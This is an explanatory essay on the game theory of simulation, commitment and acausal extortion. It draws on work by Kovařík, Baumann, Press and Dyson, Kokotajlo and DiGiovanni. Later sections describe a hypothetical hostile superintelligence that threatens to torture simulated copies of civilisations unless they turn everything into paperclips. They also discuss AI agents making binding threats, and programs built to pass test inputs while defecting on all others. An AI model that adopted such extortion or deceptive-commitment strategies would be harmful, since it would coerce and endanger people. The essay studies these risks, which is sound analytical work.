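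In other games, simulation can hurt either player or both. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 10, and the simulator wins a dollar if the numbers match and loses a dollar otherwise. She loses 80 cents on average without simulation, but wins every time if simulation is free.

Simulation hurts both players if cooperation depends on keeping a secret. In one example, two partners can start a business that would earn each of them 100. One partner protects the joint profit with a four-letter password. The other could steal the money by guessing the password, but she would never try, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. With cheap simulation she could predict the password and take the money, so her partner would refuse to start the business. In some other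 games, both players do best when simulation has an intermediate cost, because one would opt out if it were free and the other would opt out if it were too expensive.

Working out which case applies can be hard. If the payoffs are random numbers, so that no two are equal, and the simulation cost is low, the time needed to find every equilibrium grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table. Each player then mixes at most two actions, which leaves few combinations to examine. Without that assumption, solving simulation games can be as hard as solving games in general. A game with *n* actions for each player can have at least 2^*n* simulation costs at which the equilibria change abruptly. Deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the original ones is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large games. Agents may therefore need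 a lot of computation to find out whether they would benefit from being readable.

### A player who can randomise unpredictably

In the 2023 model, the simulator learns the other player's exact move, including the result of any coin toss. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the simulator learn only the probability of each move. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, simulating it doesn't help you beat it.

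This change eliminates cooperation in the simple trust game. In their version, Alice and Bob each get 20 if she trusts his robot and it cooperates. If it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Simulation costs 2. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Suppose Bob submits a robot that always cooperates. If Alice simulates it, she trusts it.
2. She would also trust a robot that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Bob would earn more from it.
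3. The same argument applies all the way down to 100/120, or 83.3 per cent, at which point trusting the robot earns her nothing on average. She has already paid for the simulation by then, so the cost doesn't affect whether she trusts.
4. Because she can't recover the cost, she doesn't simulate in the first place. The game is then the same as it was without simulation, and she walks out.

More generally, in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before acting and never chooses a response when another would be better for both players, learning the probabilities never adds an equilibrium that is better for both. The trust game counts as such a game because the robot's move matters only if Alice has trusted it.

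Simulation can help again if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can also trust Bob partially, which gives each of them 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, she loses 25 and he gains 25. The robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen. Bob now won't lower the robot's rate of cooperation below 75/85, or 88.2 per cent, because Alice would then switch to partial trust and he would earn less. At that rate, full trust earns her 5.88 on average, which is enough to pay for simulation.

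In equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.2 per cent robot but occasionally submits one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and otherwise trusts it partially. If simulation costs 2, Bob submits the defecting robot 8 per cent of the time and Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time. Both would otherwise have got nothing, but now Alice gets about 3.4 and Bob, the player who can randomise, gets about 17.2.

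Partial trust helps only if it offers a better ratio of gain to possible loss than full trust. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 instead of 20 to 100. Halving every payoff would not help, because the ratio would stay the same. Distant civilisations might meet this condition because of diminishing returns. A civilisation that gives up a little can choose the resources that do least good at home, so a small exchange risks less for each unit of possible gain than a large one.

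Unpredictability can also be useful. If Bob can generate a random password that Alice can't predict, their business is safe again. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games, both players can gain when simulation reveals only the probabilities of a player's moves, but not when it reveals the exact moves. They also find that simulation can help when players must trust each other and also coordinate on one of several ways to cooperate.

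### Whether a threatener gains from being predictable

A threatener has a problem much like Bobble's, since a target can ignore a threat unless the threatener has committed to carrying it out. According to a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, a threatener can commit by removing its option to back down. A distant target could learn of this commitment only by predicting the threatener, so a committed threatener would presumably want to be easy to predict.

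A game from the 2023 paper can test this. Kovařík and colleagues present it as abstract payoffs, but these fit a threat if the simulator is the target. The target's payoffs come first:

| | Threatener does not commit | Threatener commits |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Target refuses | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Committing lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 whatever the target does. So if the target can't simulate the threatener, the threatener doesn't commit and the target refuses, which gives the threatener 2 and the target 1.

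If looking reduces the target's payoff only slightly, there is a second equilibrium in which the threatener nearly always commits. Committing earns the threatener 2 for certain. If it doesn't commit, it gets 3 when the target gives in without looking and 1 when the target looks, so the two options are equal if the target looks half the time. When looking reduces the target's payoff by 0.1, the threatener fails to commit 5 per cent of the time. The target's ability to predict the threatener leaves the threatener better off and the target worse off, with average payoffs of 2 and 0.95 respectively.

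In the trust game, both players prefer the equilibrium in which Alice sometimes looks, but here only the threatener prefers the equilibrium with looking. The target prefers the original equilibrium, which exists at any cost of zero or more. A target that is sure the threatener hasn't committed learns nothing by looking, and the threatener only loses by making a commitment the target doesn't look for.

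Economists have debated how much this matters. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, recount a 2004 result by Felix Várdy. If a second player must pay even a tiny amount to see the first player's move, the first player gains nothing from commitment in any equilibrium where neither randomises. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games, a small cost of observation leaves payoffs the same as if nobody could observe the move. These results are as discouraging for Bobble as for the threatener. Cooperation survives in the trust game only because both players randomise.

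Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer reply that these results require the second player to be completely certain, without looking, of what the first has done. Any doubt about the first player's rationality, preferences or beliefs gives looking some value, and then commitment can benefit the first player again. Morgan and Vardy also found that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. Distant agents would have many such doubts, so a target might well have a reason to look.

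Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also give an example in which a firm can commit to high output before its rival chooses, and the rival sees the move with a fixed probability. If that probability is at least three quarters, the only equilibrium without randomising has the firm commit and the rival give way, even when the rival hasn't seen the move. If it is two thirds or less, the firm doesn't commit. By analogy, not looking would protect a target poorly if the threatener expected it to look most of the time.

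A target could also have other reasons to look. In the model, if someone pays the target enough to make looking profitable in itself, it always looks, and the only remaining equilibrium is the one with the threat. Nobody can pay a distant civilisation to look. But if the suffering-reducers were already studying distant civilisations to find trading partners, they might discover threats without extra work. This suggests that predicting distant civilisations in order to trade with them could also expose the suffering-reducers to extortion.

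All of this assumes that the simulator makes the best reply to whatever it sees. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits their results, and the limitation matters more for threats than for trade. Alice wants to trust a cooperative assistant, but a target would often prefer to be an agent that refuses even after seeing the threatener's commitment. It also matters who simulates whom. If the threatener simulated the target, the target would in effect move first, and in a standard threat game the equilibrium in which the target gives in would disappear.

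### What the model assumes about the players

Alice knows that Bobble exists, what it can do and what both of them stand to gain. The suffering-reducers would have to work all of this out about the art-lovers, and they would need resources to find a suitable partner as well as to predict it. The art-lovers might also have options that the suffering-reducers had never thought of.

The 2023 model also assumes that the simulation is perfectly accurate. Kovařík and colleagues note that in practice, the other party might supply fake code or change it after sharing it, and that the simulated agent must be unable to tell the simulation from the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues similarly point out that if one player only sees how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the other can write a program that passes the tests and defects on all other inputs.

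Distant agents would have to build their models from general knowledge, so they would probably learn something like "civilisations of this kind cooperate about 80 per cent of the time". This is closer to the 2024 model, in which a partner has a reason to cooperate only as much as it must. But distant agents would learn less than Alice does in that model, because she learns the probabilities for the particular robot she faces.

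Only Alice simulates the other player in these models, but Bobble still has to know that she can and roughly how much she gives up to do so, because that knowledge is why it cooperates. If the art-lovers had no idea that anyone might be simulating them, they would have no reason to behave like trustworthy partners. In a trade where each side gives something up, both need assurance that the other will cooperate. If each seeks it by simulating the other, they face the regress that program games have to overcome.

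As in program games, even a causal decision theorist would have a reason to cooperate in Bobble's position, because Alice runs the code that Bobble wrote. The art-lovers would have such a reason only if they accepted evidential or updateless reasoning.

Bobble can make itself easier to check by sharing its code. The 2024 paper adds that a player who wants to be trusted might simplify its robot or subsidise the analysis, while one in an adversarial relationship might deliberately make its robot harder to understand. Distant agents can't send code or subsidies, but they could follow a policy simple enough for others to deduce. A threatener could do this as easily as a trader, but a potential trading partner has more reason to look for such a policy than a potential target does.

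## A threat against a target whose answer can be predicted

Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing threats that could cause suffering on a vast scale, analyses a simple case in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. These are the possible results, in dollars:

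| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No threat (the default outcome) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bob pays | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | 9,500 | 0 |

Once Bob has refused, Alice only loses money by pressing the button. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, considered this typical of threats. He thought the threatener's problem was to make the threat plausible enough for the victim to comply. How plausible it must be depends on the amounts at stake.

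### What the threat requires of each side

Suppose Alice always follows through, and Bob pays with probability *p*. The threat then earns her an average of

1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*)

which is positive if *p* is above one third. If she must also spend an amount *C* on modelling Bob before she can threaten him, for example to find out what he would hate to lose, the threshold rises to (500 + *C*)/1,500. It reaches one half when *C* is $250. When *C* is $1,000 or more, the threat can't pay at all.

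Alice might also want to predict Bob's answer, so that she can threaten him only if he would pay. With a perfect prediction, she would never lose the $500. The prediction is worth most to her when *p* is one third, because threatening Bob without it then only breaks even on average, while using it earns her an average of $333. If *p* is 90 per cent, the prediction is worth only $50, and she may as well threaten him without it.

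Paying would cost Bob $1,000, while refusing risks a loss of $10,000. If Alice spares those who pay, Bob does better to pay whenever the chance that she would punish a refusal exceeds 10 per cent, so paying is better even if he is 85 per cent sure that she is bluffing. The dependence d must therefore exceed 0.1, compared with one third in the invented trade between two civilisations. A threat of large harm can thus work with weaker prediction.

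Trade can also work on weak prediction if the possible gain is large enough, as in Oesterheld's example, where d only has to exceed 0.01. But raising the stake usually burdens a trader more than a threatener, because a trader has to deliver when the exchange succeeds and a threatener only when the threat fails. Suppose Alice could double the harm to Bob by spending another $500 when she pressed the button. If he was 95 per cent likely to pay, this would cost her an average of $25. A trader who doubled the promised benefit would bear the extra cost nearly every time.

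Alice also chooses how much to demand:

| Demand | Alice gains if Bob's chance of paying is above | Bob gains by paying if the chance of punishment is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 98% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 33% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 9% | 50% |
| $9,000 | 5% | 90% |

Bob might readily pay $10, but that hardly justifies Alice's risk. A demand for $9,000 would justify it, but Bob would gain little by paying that much.

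Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only under three conditions. The threatener must stand to gain more than it could lose. Complying must hurt the target less than the further loss it would suffer if the threatener followed through. Carrying out the threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. Here, demands between $500 and $5,000 meet all three. When the demand is for money, the third condition follows from the other two, because the demand must be more than Alice's possible loss and less than half of Bob's. But distant agents can't hand anything over, so the threatener's gain from compliance may be unrelated to the target's loss.

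### Counterthreats and hidden values

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it after Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. Alice then gains from the threat only if Bob's chance of paying is above 71 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when he has no button.

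But Bob now has slightly more reason to pay, because paying becomes worthwhile at a 9 per cent chance of punishment instead of 10. So the counterthreat helps him only if Alice can predict his retaliation and takes it into account before she makes her threat. Otherwise, his button just adds to the damage. Baumann suggests that people may find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

Bob could also hide what he values to make it harder for Alice to choose an effective threat. If half of her threats would destroy something he didn't care about, the average harm would fall to $5,000, and he would pay only if the chance of punishment was above 20 per cent. But hiding his values would also make trade harder, because potential trading partners need to know what he values.

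Baumann also suggests holding resources that a threatener can't use. If Bob had a PhD instead of money, and Alice's button would annul it, he would have nothing to give her. This would protect a distant civilisation less, because the threatener would want it to do something that most civilisations presumably could do, such as make art.

### Who predicts whom

Baumann's Alice can tell Bob what she wants. If there is no contact between them, Bob has to work out for himself that she has adopted the threat. The table shows what happens in each case if the players respond in their own interests to whatever they can predict:

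| Who can predict the other | Alice can announce the threat | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | She threatens if more than a third of people like Bob would pay | Bob doesn't know of the threat, so it gains her nothing |
| Alice only | She threatens only if she expects Bob to pay | Bob doesn't know of the threat, so it gains her nothing |
| Bob only | Bob foresees that she will follow through, and pays | Bob deduces the threat, and pays |
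| Both | No obvious solution | No obvious solution |

Without contact, Bob is protected if he can't predict Alice, because her commitment then makes no difference to whether he pays, and she risks $500 for nothing. Acausal extortion therefore requires the target to predict the threatener. The threatener doesn't need to predict a particular target's answer, but needs reason to think that more than a third of such targets would deduce the threat and pay.

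If Alice can announce the threat and only she can predict, Bob does best if he is someone who would refuse, since she doesn't threaten such people. But he has to realise that she is predicting him. Otherwise he will consider the threat only once it arrives, when giving in looks better.

If only Bob can predict, Alice can make a commitment and rely on him to verify it, which is like having the first move. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes this as a counterintuitive benefit of being the worse predictor.

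The game of Chicken has the same feature. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who can foresee that the other won't swerve has to swerve or crash. Brams's *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* identifies six games in which omniscience can handicap a player in this way.

Foreseeing the other side's move doesn't in itself harm the predictor. An online discussion, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers an ultimatum game in which a perfect predictor proposes how to divide $10, and both players get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. A responder who holds out for $9 gets it. One participant points out that the predictor still does better than anyone else would against this responder, because it knows to offer $9 and so keeps $1. The predictor's disadvantage is that the responder adopted the demand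 only because the predictor would foresee it.

The same predictability can help both players when their interests are closer. In *Stabilizing unstable outcomes in prediction games*, Brams and Kilgour studied games in which one player predicts the other's choice with better than even accuracy, and the other knows how accurate the predictor is. In one class of these games, the only equilibrium is worse for both players than some cooperative outcome. A good enough predictor can bring about the cooperative outcome, because the other player chooses with the predictor's likely response in mind. The result doesn't extend to the prisoner's dilemma, because it assumes that the predictor has no move that is best whatever the other player does.

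### When both can predict

If Alice and Bob can read each other's code, Bob might refuse to give in to threats, and Alice, foreseeing this, would not bother to threaten him. As Baumann points out, it is just as plausible that Alice verifiably commits to carrying out her threat, and that Bob foresees this and gives in. Baumann concludes that it is unclear whether better prediction on both sides benefits the threatener or the target.

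The folk theorem for program games allows both "no threat" and "Bob pays" as equilibria, because each outcome gives both players at least their guaranteed minimum. Alice's minimum is $10,000, because she can leave the button alone. Bob's is zero, because she can destroy his money whatever he does. The theorem rules out an outcome in which Bob always refuses and Alice always presses the button, because it leaves her with only $9,500.

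Perfect prediction on both sides should at least prevent threats from being carried out. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann notes that a threatener who foresees that the target will give in won't have to carry out the threat, and one who foresees refusal won't make it. A commenter replied that a threatener could choose not to read the target's code. Its commitment to threaten regardless would then be credible, because it wouldn't know what kind of agent it faced. A target could likewise choose not to find out whether the threatener was committed. Staying ignorant in this way takes no resources, although the threatener would still have to learn what the target values.

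### A target that always refuses

An updateless target chooses its policy before learning whether anyone has threatened it. According to the usual argument, it should choose to refuse threats. If threateners can predict this, they have nothing to gain from threatening it, so it never suffers the threatened harm. A causal decision theorist who hadn't committed in advance would give in to a sufficiently credible threat.

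How well this works depends on how accurately Alice predicts. Suppose the probability that she threatens someone is *u* if they would pay and *v* if they would refuse, and that she always carries out the threat if they refuse. Bob then loses 1,000*u* on average if his policy is to pay, and 10,000*v* if his policy is to refuse. Refusing is therefore better only if Alice is more than ten times as likely to threaten someone who would pay as someone who would refuse.

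If Alice predicts payers and refusers equally well and threatens everyone she expects to pay, refusing is better for Bob only if her accuracy exceeds 10/11 (about 91 per cent). At 80 per cent, Bob loses $800 on average by paying and $2,000 by refusing, so even an updateless Bob should pay. If the harm were $100,000, her accuracy would have to exceed 99 per cent. In the invented trade, 67 per cent was enough. Bob's safety also depends on Alice's ability to predict him, which he can't supply.

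Bob could reduce his losses by sometimes paying. If he pays with probability just under one third, Alice loses a little on average by making the threat, so she still has no reason to make it. If she makes it anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average instead of $10,000. But this works only if Alice can predict how likely he is to pay but not whether he will. If she could foresee his choice, she would threaten him exactly when he was going to pay.

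Updateless reasoning might also discourage threateners. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an agent that reasons as though it didn't yet know whether it would be the threatener or the target. If similar agents would make the same choice, a policy of threatening others also exposes the agent to threats. Suppose targets pay 90% of the time. With Baumann's amounts, a threatener gains $850 on average and a target loses $1,900, so an agent with an equal chance of being either expects to lose $525. This expected loss should deter the agent only if its choice is closely correlated with the choices of agents that might threaten it. An agent that is sure it will never be a target has much less reason to hold back, unless it is updateless.

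### A threatener that does the same

Alice can make the same kind of commitment as Bob. She can adopt a policy of making the threat and carrying it out regardless of what she predicts, in the hope that Bob will respond to the policy by paying. Bob's policy of refusing likewise depends on Alice responding to it by not threatening him. Neither policy works if both agents have stopped responding to each other.

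DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, observes that two updateless agents who both avoid using information that would weaken their bargaining position are in effect playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. The more each expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to be aggressive. They might also start with different expectations, and each might try to commit before the other does. DiGiovanni is writing about advanced AI systems, but the point applies to any pair of agents.

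Both sides can choose reasonably given their beliefs and still end up with the worst outcome. Suppose Alice believes that half of all targets would pay. Threatening without first predicting the target's answer then earns her $250 on average. Suppose Bob believes that threateners always threaten people who would pay, but that only 5 per cent would threaten someone who was sure to refuse. Paying then costs him $1,000, while refusing costs him $500 on average. If Alice threatens Bob, he refuses and she carries out the threat, so she loses $500 and he loses $10,000.

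DiGiovanni mainly argues against the proposal that an agent should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that this would solve the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopted the same policy, or if the other side could be relied on to make its best response. He doubts that either is true. If an agent refuses to let its policy depend on the other's so that nobody can exploit it, it can't be confident that the other isn't doing the same.

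He also doesn't expect all capable agents to reach the same policy. Two agents who accept the same decision theory may model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. The most effective way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories could reasonably bargain differently.

One commenter objected that an agent might refrain from demanding too much because it could simulate the other side and see that it would refuse. DiGiovanni replied that, by the same reasoning, an agent committed to a high demand could expect the other side to see its commitment and give way. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be normal, since a wider range of agents would accept fair ones, and he expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. But he doesn't think this follows from their being rational or updateless.

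In Baumann's example, Bob loses 20 times as much as Alice from a clash, which favours Alice as the threatener. But she can avoid a clash without losing anything by not making the threat, whereas Bob can avoid it only by giving her what she demands. If she believed that seven in ten targets would refuse, she would do better to threaten none of them.

### Extortion in a repeated game

When two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, one of them can extort the other without announcing a threat. Press and Dyson (2012, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*) found strategies that let one player enforce a fixed relationship between both players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. They derived most of their results for prisoner's dilemmas in general, but their numerical examples use the same payoffs as the program games (5, 3,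 1 and 0).

An extortioner can ensure, for example, that the amount by which her average exceeds 1 is always three times the amount by which her opponent's does. She only has to remember the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that she cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If her opponent always defects, they soon both defect in the same round and keep defecting, and each averages 1. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4, so she averages 3.73 and he averages 1.91. Always cooperating gives him his highest possible average, and it also gives her the highest average for her strategy. She can raise her average towards 4.33 by choosing a factor higher than three, but his then falls towards 1, which gives him less reason to cooperate.

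Press and Dyson tested the strategy against a player who adapts by making small changes that improve his own score, without considering what his opponent is thinking. With an extortion factor of five, the extortioner ended up averaging 3.94 and her opponent 1.59 in all ten runs they plotted. Remembering more of the earlier rounds wouldn't help him. The extortioner doesn't need to predict him in detail. As Press and Dyson point out, once she knows that he adapts in this way, she can leave her strategy unchanged.

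The result may be different if the victim has a theory of mind, meaning he recognises that the extortioner has a strategy and could change it in response to him. He can then refuse to cooperate, which hurts them both, in the hope that she will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game. But refusing achieves nothing if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention to him, so modelling her helps him only if she is still responding to what he does.

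The same mathematics can support an agreement. Either player can hold the other's average score at any level from 1 to 3, whatever the other does. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, a published discussion of the result, Press describes a treaty in which each player sets the other's score at 3 and temporarily lowers it if the other cheats. Cheating gains nothing, because neither player can raise their own score. However, both players have to understand these strategies to make the treaty, while extortion requires only the extortioner to understand them.

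Players in a repeated game are in causal contact, so a victim can learn to comply without knowing about the extortion. Press and Dyson's adaptive player never works out that anyone is extorting him, and just finds that cooperating more improves his score. Distant civilisations have no earlier rounds to learn from, so a target that didn't model the threatener would have no reason to comply. A player without a theory of mind is therefore immune to acausal extortion, even though it is the easiest victim in a repeated game.

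## A civilisation that simulates a hostile superintelligence

If being unable to model a threatener makes a target immune to acausal extortion, a target that is able to model one might protect itself by choosing not to. The April 2025 online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* tests this idea with a thought experiment. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

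Suppose that in 2050 humanity has more resources than it will ever need and a superintelligence that shares its values. Out of curiosity, people ask the AI to simulate other ways history could have gone. In half of the simulations, a different AI takes over and turns everything into paperclips. People studying this AI find that it is talking to them. It knows that some civilisations will simulate it, and says that it will eventually be able to simulate them too and will torture them if they aren't making enough paperclips. Switching off the simulation won't help, because a similar AI will exist elsewhere in the universe.

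The civilisation checks the superintelligence's code, finds that it would carry out the threat, and starts making paperclips. The superintelligence also demands that they let humanity die out and turn every atom into paperclips, and they usually agree to this too. It adds this demand because it has predicted that they will be more likely to make paperclips if doing so without dying out looks like a compromise.

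### What makes the threat work

The paperclip AI can't send a message to another part of the universe, so it makes its threat by behaving in a way that anyone who simulates it will see. The target learns of the threat by running the simulation itself.

This works only if the target looks and has some reason to believe the threat. Larger demands require stronger reasons, as in Baumann's example. If the demand is for everything a civilisation has, the target needs something close to proof, which the code provides.

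The target must also care about the harm. A comment by the post's author describes such threats as simulating the other side and torturing the simulations, so the victims would be copies. A civilisation might care about its copies or worry that it was one of them.

The AI needs to know that some civilisations will simulate it and what they dread. It must also be able to find out later whether they complied. If it tortured copies of everyone or of nobody, complying would make no difference and d would be zero. To punish only those who refuse, it has to predict civilisations that are themselves predicting it, which is probably the most resource-intensive part of the scheme.

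The post's remedy is for the civilisation to commit, before simulating anything, to refusing all threats and answering any harm with half as much harm to the aggressor. As in the two-player case, refusing in advance deters only a threatener that foresees the refusal. The paperclip AI expects to be able to simulate its targets eventually, so it should foresee the refusal and threaten only civilisations that haven't made the commitment. But it makes its threat before it can simulate them. If it has already bound itself to punish everyone who refuses, discovering the refusal later won't stop it.

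### Threats that never arrive

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) pointed out that telling a child to stop crying or get something to cry about is useless if the child is crying too loudly to hear. People sometimes avoid threats on purpose, as when children avoid a parent's warning glance because a parent who knows they saw it is obliged to punish them if they ignore it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling adds that if someone can't hear or understand a threat, "you very likely will not even make it".

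Schelling's example of a witness in custody is closer to the acausal case. The witness may guess that someone will punish him for the wrong testimony, but he is hard to intimidate into lying if nobody can tell him what to say. A distant target likewise has to work out what the threatener wants. The target might infer from general reasoning that hostile AIs exist and make threats, but it learns from the simulation that this one wants paperclips. The simulation also gives the target what Schelling calls evidence of the commitment, which someone who claims over the telephone to have a loaded gun can't provide.

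A threatener may carry out a threat that its target never received if it thinks the threat got through. Schelling advises soldiers facing a riot to look impassive and avoid eye contact, so that the crowd can tell its threats aren't getting through. A distant civilisation can't show the AI that it hasn't run the simulation, so the AI would have to predict this.

Baumann's amounts give a sense of how much this matters. Suppose the AI gains 1,000 from each civilisation that complies and loses 500 for each one it punishes, and that 90 per cent of those that simulate it comply. For every 100 civilisations, its total gain is:

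| Civilisations that look | If it punishes only those that looked and refused | If it punishes all that don't comply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17,000 | −23,000 |
| 40 | 34,000 | 4,000 |

The AI always does better to spare civilisations that never looked, since its threat can't have influenced them and punishing them uses resources. If it can't tell which ones looked, the threat benefits it only when more than a third of all civilisations look and comply. Ignorance is therefore a good defence unless many other civilisations look and the AI punishes indiscriminately because it can't tell which ones did.

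This suggests an asymmetry between trade and threats:

| | Does it gain from being seen? | Does it gain from looking? |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Yes, because its partner can confirm that it will deliver | Yes, because it can confirm that its partner will deliver |
| Threatener | Yes, because its target must know of the threat | Yes, if it can then avoid threatening those who would refuse |
| Target that would give in | No, because threateners will know that it pays | No, because it may find a threat |
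| Target committed to refusing | Yes, because this can deter threats | Not from finding threats, but it can look for partners |

Both sides of a trade want information to flow between them, but the target of extortion can gain by blocking that information, and the threatener can't force the target to look at it.

### What a target gives up by not looking

In the comments, the post's author describes acausal trade as a pair of simulations. The first side simulates the second to confirm that its offer is honest, and the second then simulates the first to confirm that it has agreed. A civilisation that refuses to simulate anyone can't trade this way.

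Suppose a civilisation that would give in to threats can simulate one distant agent, chosen at random. It gains 2,000 if the agent is a trader, as in the invented trade, and loses 1,000 if the agent is a threatener. The simulation is worthwhile on average if threateners are less than twice as common as traders. If threateners demanded 100,000, it would be worthwhile only if traders were more than 50 times as common as threateners. The size of the worst demand may therefore matter more than how often threats occur.

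A filter might allow trade while keeping threats out. Schelling notes that a mediator can compare two parties' offers and announce whether they are compatible without revealing either. This is useful because nobody can convincingly promise to forget what they have seen. A civilisation could build a program that simulated distant agents, reported any offers and deleted any threats. But identifying a threat would require information about the other agent's default outcome. The program's makers would also have to decide how it should respond before they knew what it would find.

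A civilisation may also be unable to avoid simulating a distant agent, because thinking about what the agent would probably do is already a crude simulation of it. By 13 April 2025, the post's author had acknowledged that the remedy relies on a civilisation settling its commitments without "accidentally" imagining the other side accurately enough to receive a threat. The author still gave the remedy a 75 per cent chance of working.

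A threatener that relied on being imagined rather than simulated would have to demand less, and its demand would have to be easy to guess. If Baumann's Bob concluded from general reasoning that refusing a demand carried a 15 per cent risk of punishment, he would pay $1,000 but not $5,000. Refusing to simulate therefore protects a civilisation better against extreme demands than against modest ones. General reasoning can also support trade if the possible gain is large enough compared with what the civilisation would give up.

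### The hurry to commit

Both the remedy and the threat rely on committing before learning what the other side will do. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can push agents into committing too soon. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore whether someone's past misconduct created the options they face. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control those who commit later.

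Which agent commits "first" here depends on what commitments each already knows about when it makes its own, not on clock time. In the paperclip story, the AI commits before it knows anything about the particular people simulating it, and they learn of its commitment before making theirs. It would still have committed first in this sense if it had lived a billion years after them.

The danger is that both sides commit without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and each decide to heavily punish bullies, meaning anyone who demands more than a fair share. But they define a fair share differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the AIs meet years later, they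 are locked into war.

The formulas can give very different divisions. Suppose two agents divide 100 units of a resource, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If the first agent insists on 67 and the second regards any demand above 50 as an attack, they will fight even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

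Kokotajlo doesn't think foreseeing this would be enough for intelligent agents to avoid it. They would be better off collectively if they all thought longer before committing, but each gains by committing earlier, when it knows less. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

A commenter objected that a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't observe it. In Chicken, for example, a driver who wears a blindfold can defeat an opponent who throws away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that the opponent can still see the blindfolded driver, so driving blind is itself a commitment to act on what one already believes, in the hope that the other side will notice and adapt. On this view, a civilisation that refuses to simulate anyone is still taking part in the race.

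Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented timeless decision theory, a forerunner of the functional and updateless theories, made a stronger objection. He thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. If someone demands $6 of a $10 prize that he thinks they should split equally, he would accept with a probability just under 5/6. The demand would then earn slightly less on average than the $5 from an equal split. He would accept a demand for $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time. DiGiovanni criticises this kind of policy.

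Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases well, but he wasn't confident that the AIs people actually build would. He has since become fairly optimistic, partly because aggressive commitments work only if most other agents give in. If many of them have some defence against exploitation, a bully wastes resources and gets into fights. He also notes that kidnapping is rare in most countries, even though most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative. But he credits governments with suppressing it, and distant civilisations have no government in common.

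### Two claims on one pie

The 2025 post argues that an agent need not hurry to commit, because it has only two deadlines. It must commit before it simulates the other side, and before its own deliberations have used so much computing power that nobody else can simulate them.

Two agents who each commit to taking a share of a pie before seeing the other's commitment may still clash. The proposed solution is to limit the damage from a small clash. If both choose 49 per cent, there is no conflict. If both choose 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51.

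1. Each agent takes 50 per cent of the pie and destroys one point of the other's share, leaving 49.
2. Each is now two points short of 51, so it destroys one more point, leaving 48.
3. Each is now three points short, so its extra punishment rises from 1 point to 1.5, leaving 47.5.
4. The shares continue to 47.25, 47.125 and so on, and settle at 47.

If both agents commit to claiming *c* per cent, where *c* is between 50 and about 67, each ends up with 200 − 3*c* per cent. Each agent therefore loses three percentage points for every point by which both claims exceed an equal split. If both claim 55 per cent, each gets 35, and if both claim 60, each gets 20.

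The extra half-point punishment is meant to deter large claims. Suppose one agent commits to 51 per cent and the other to 70. If the first only cuts the second back to 49, the second does no worse than if it had claimed 49. With the extra punishment, the second gets 28. But the second punishes the first in return, leaving it with 9 instead of the 19.5 it would have had if it hadn't applied the extra punishment.

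The author expects superintelligent agents to predict each other's biases well enough to keep any overlap between their claims small. If the claims add up to less than the whole pie, backup commitments can divide the rest.

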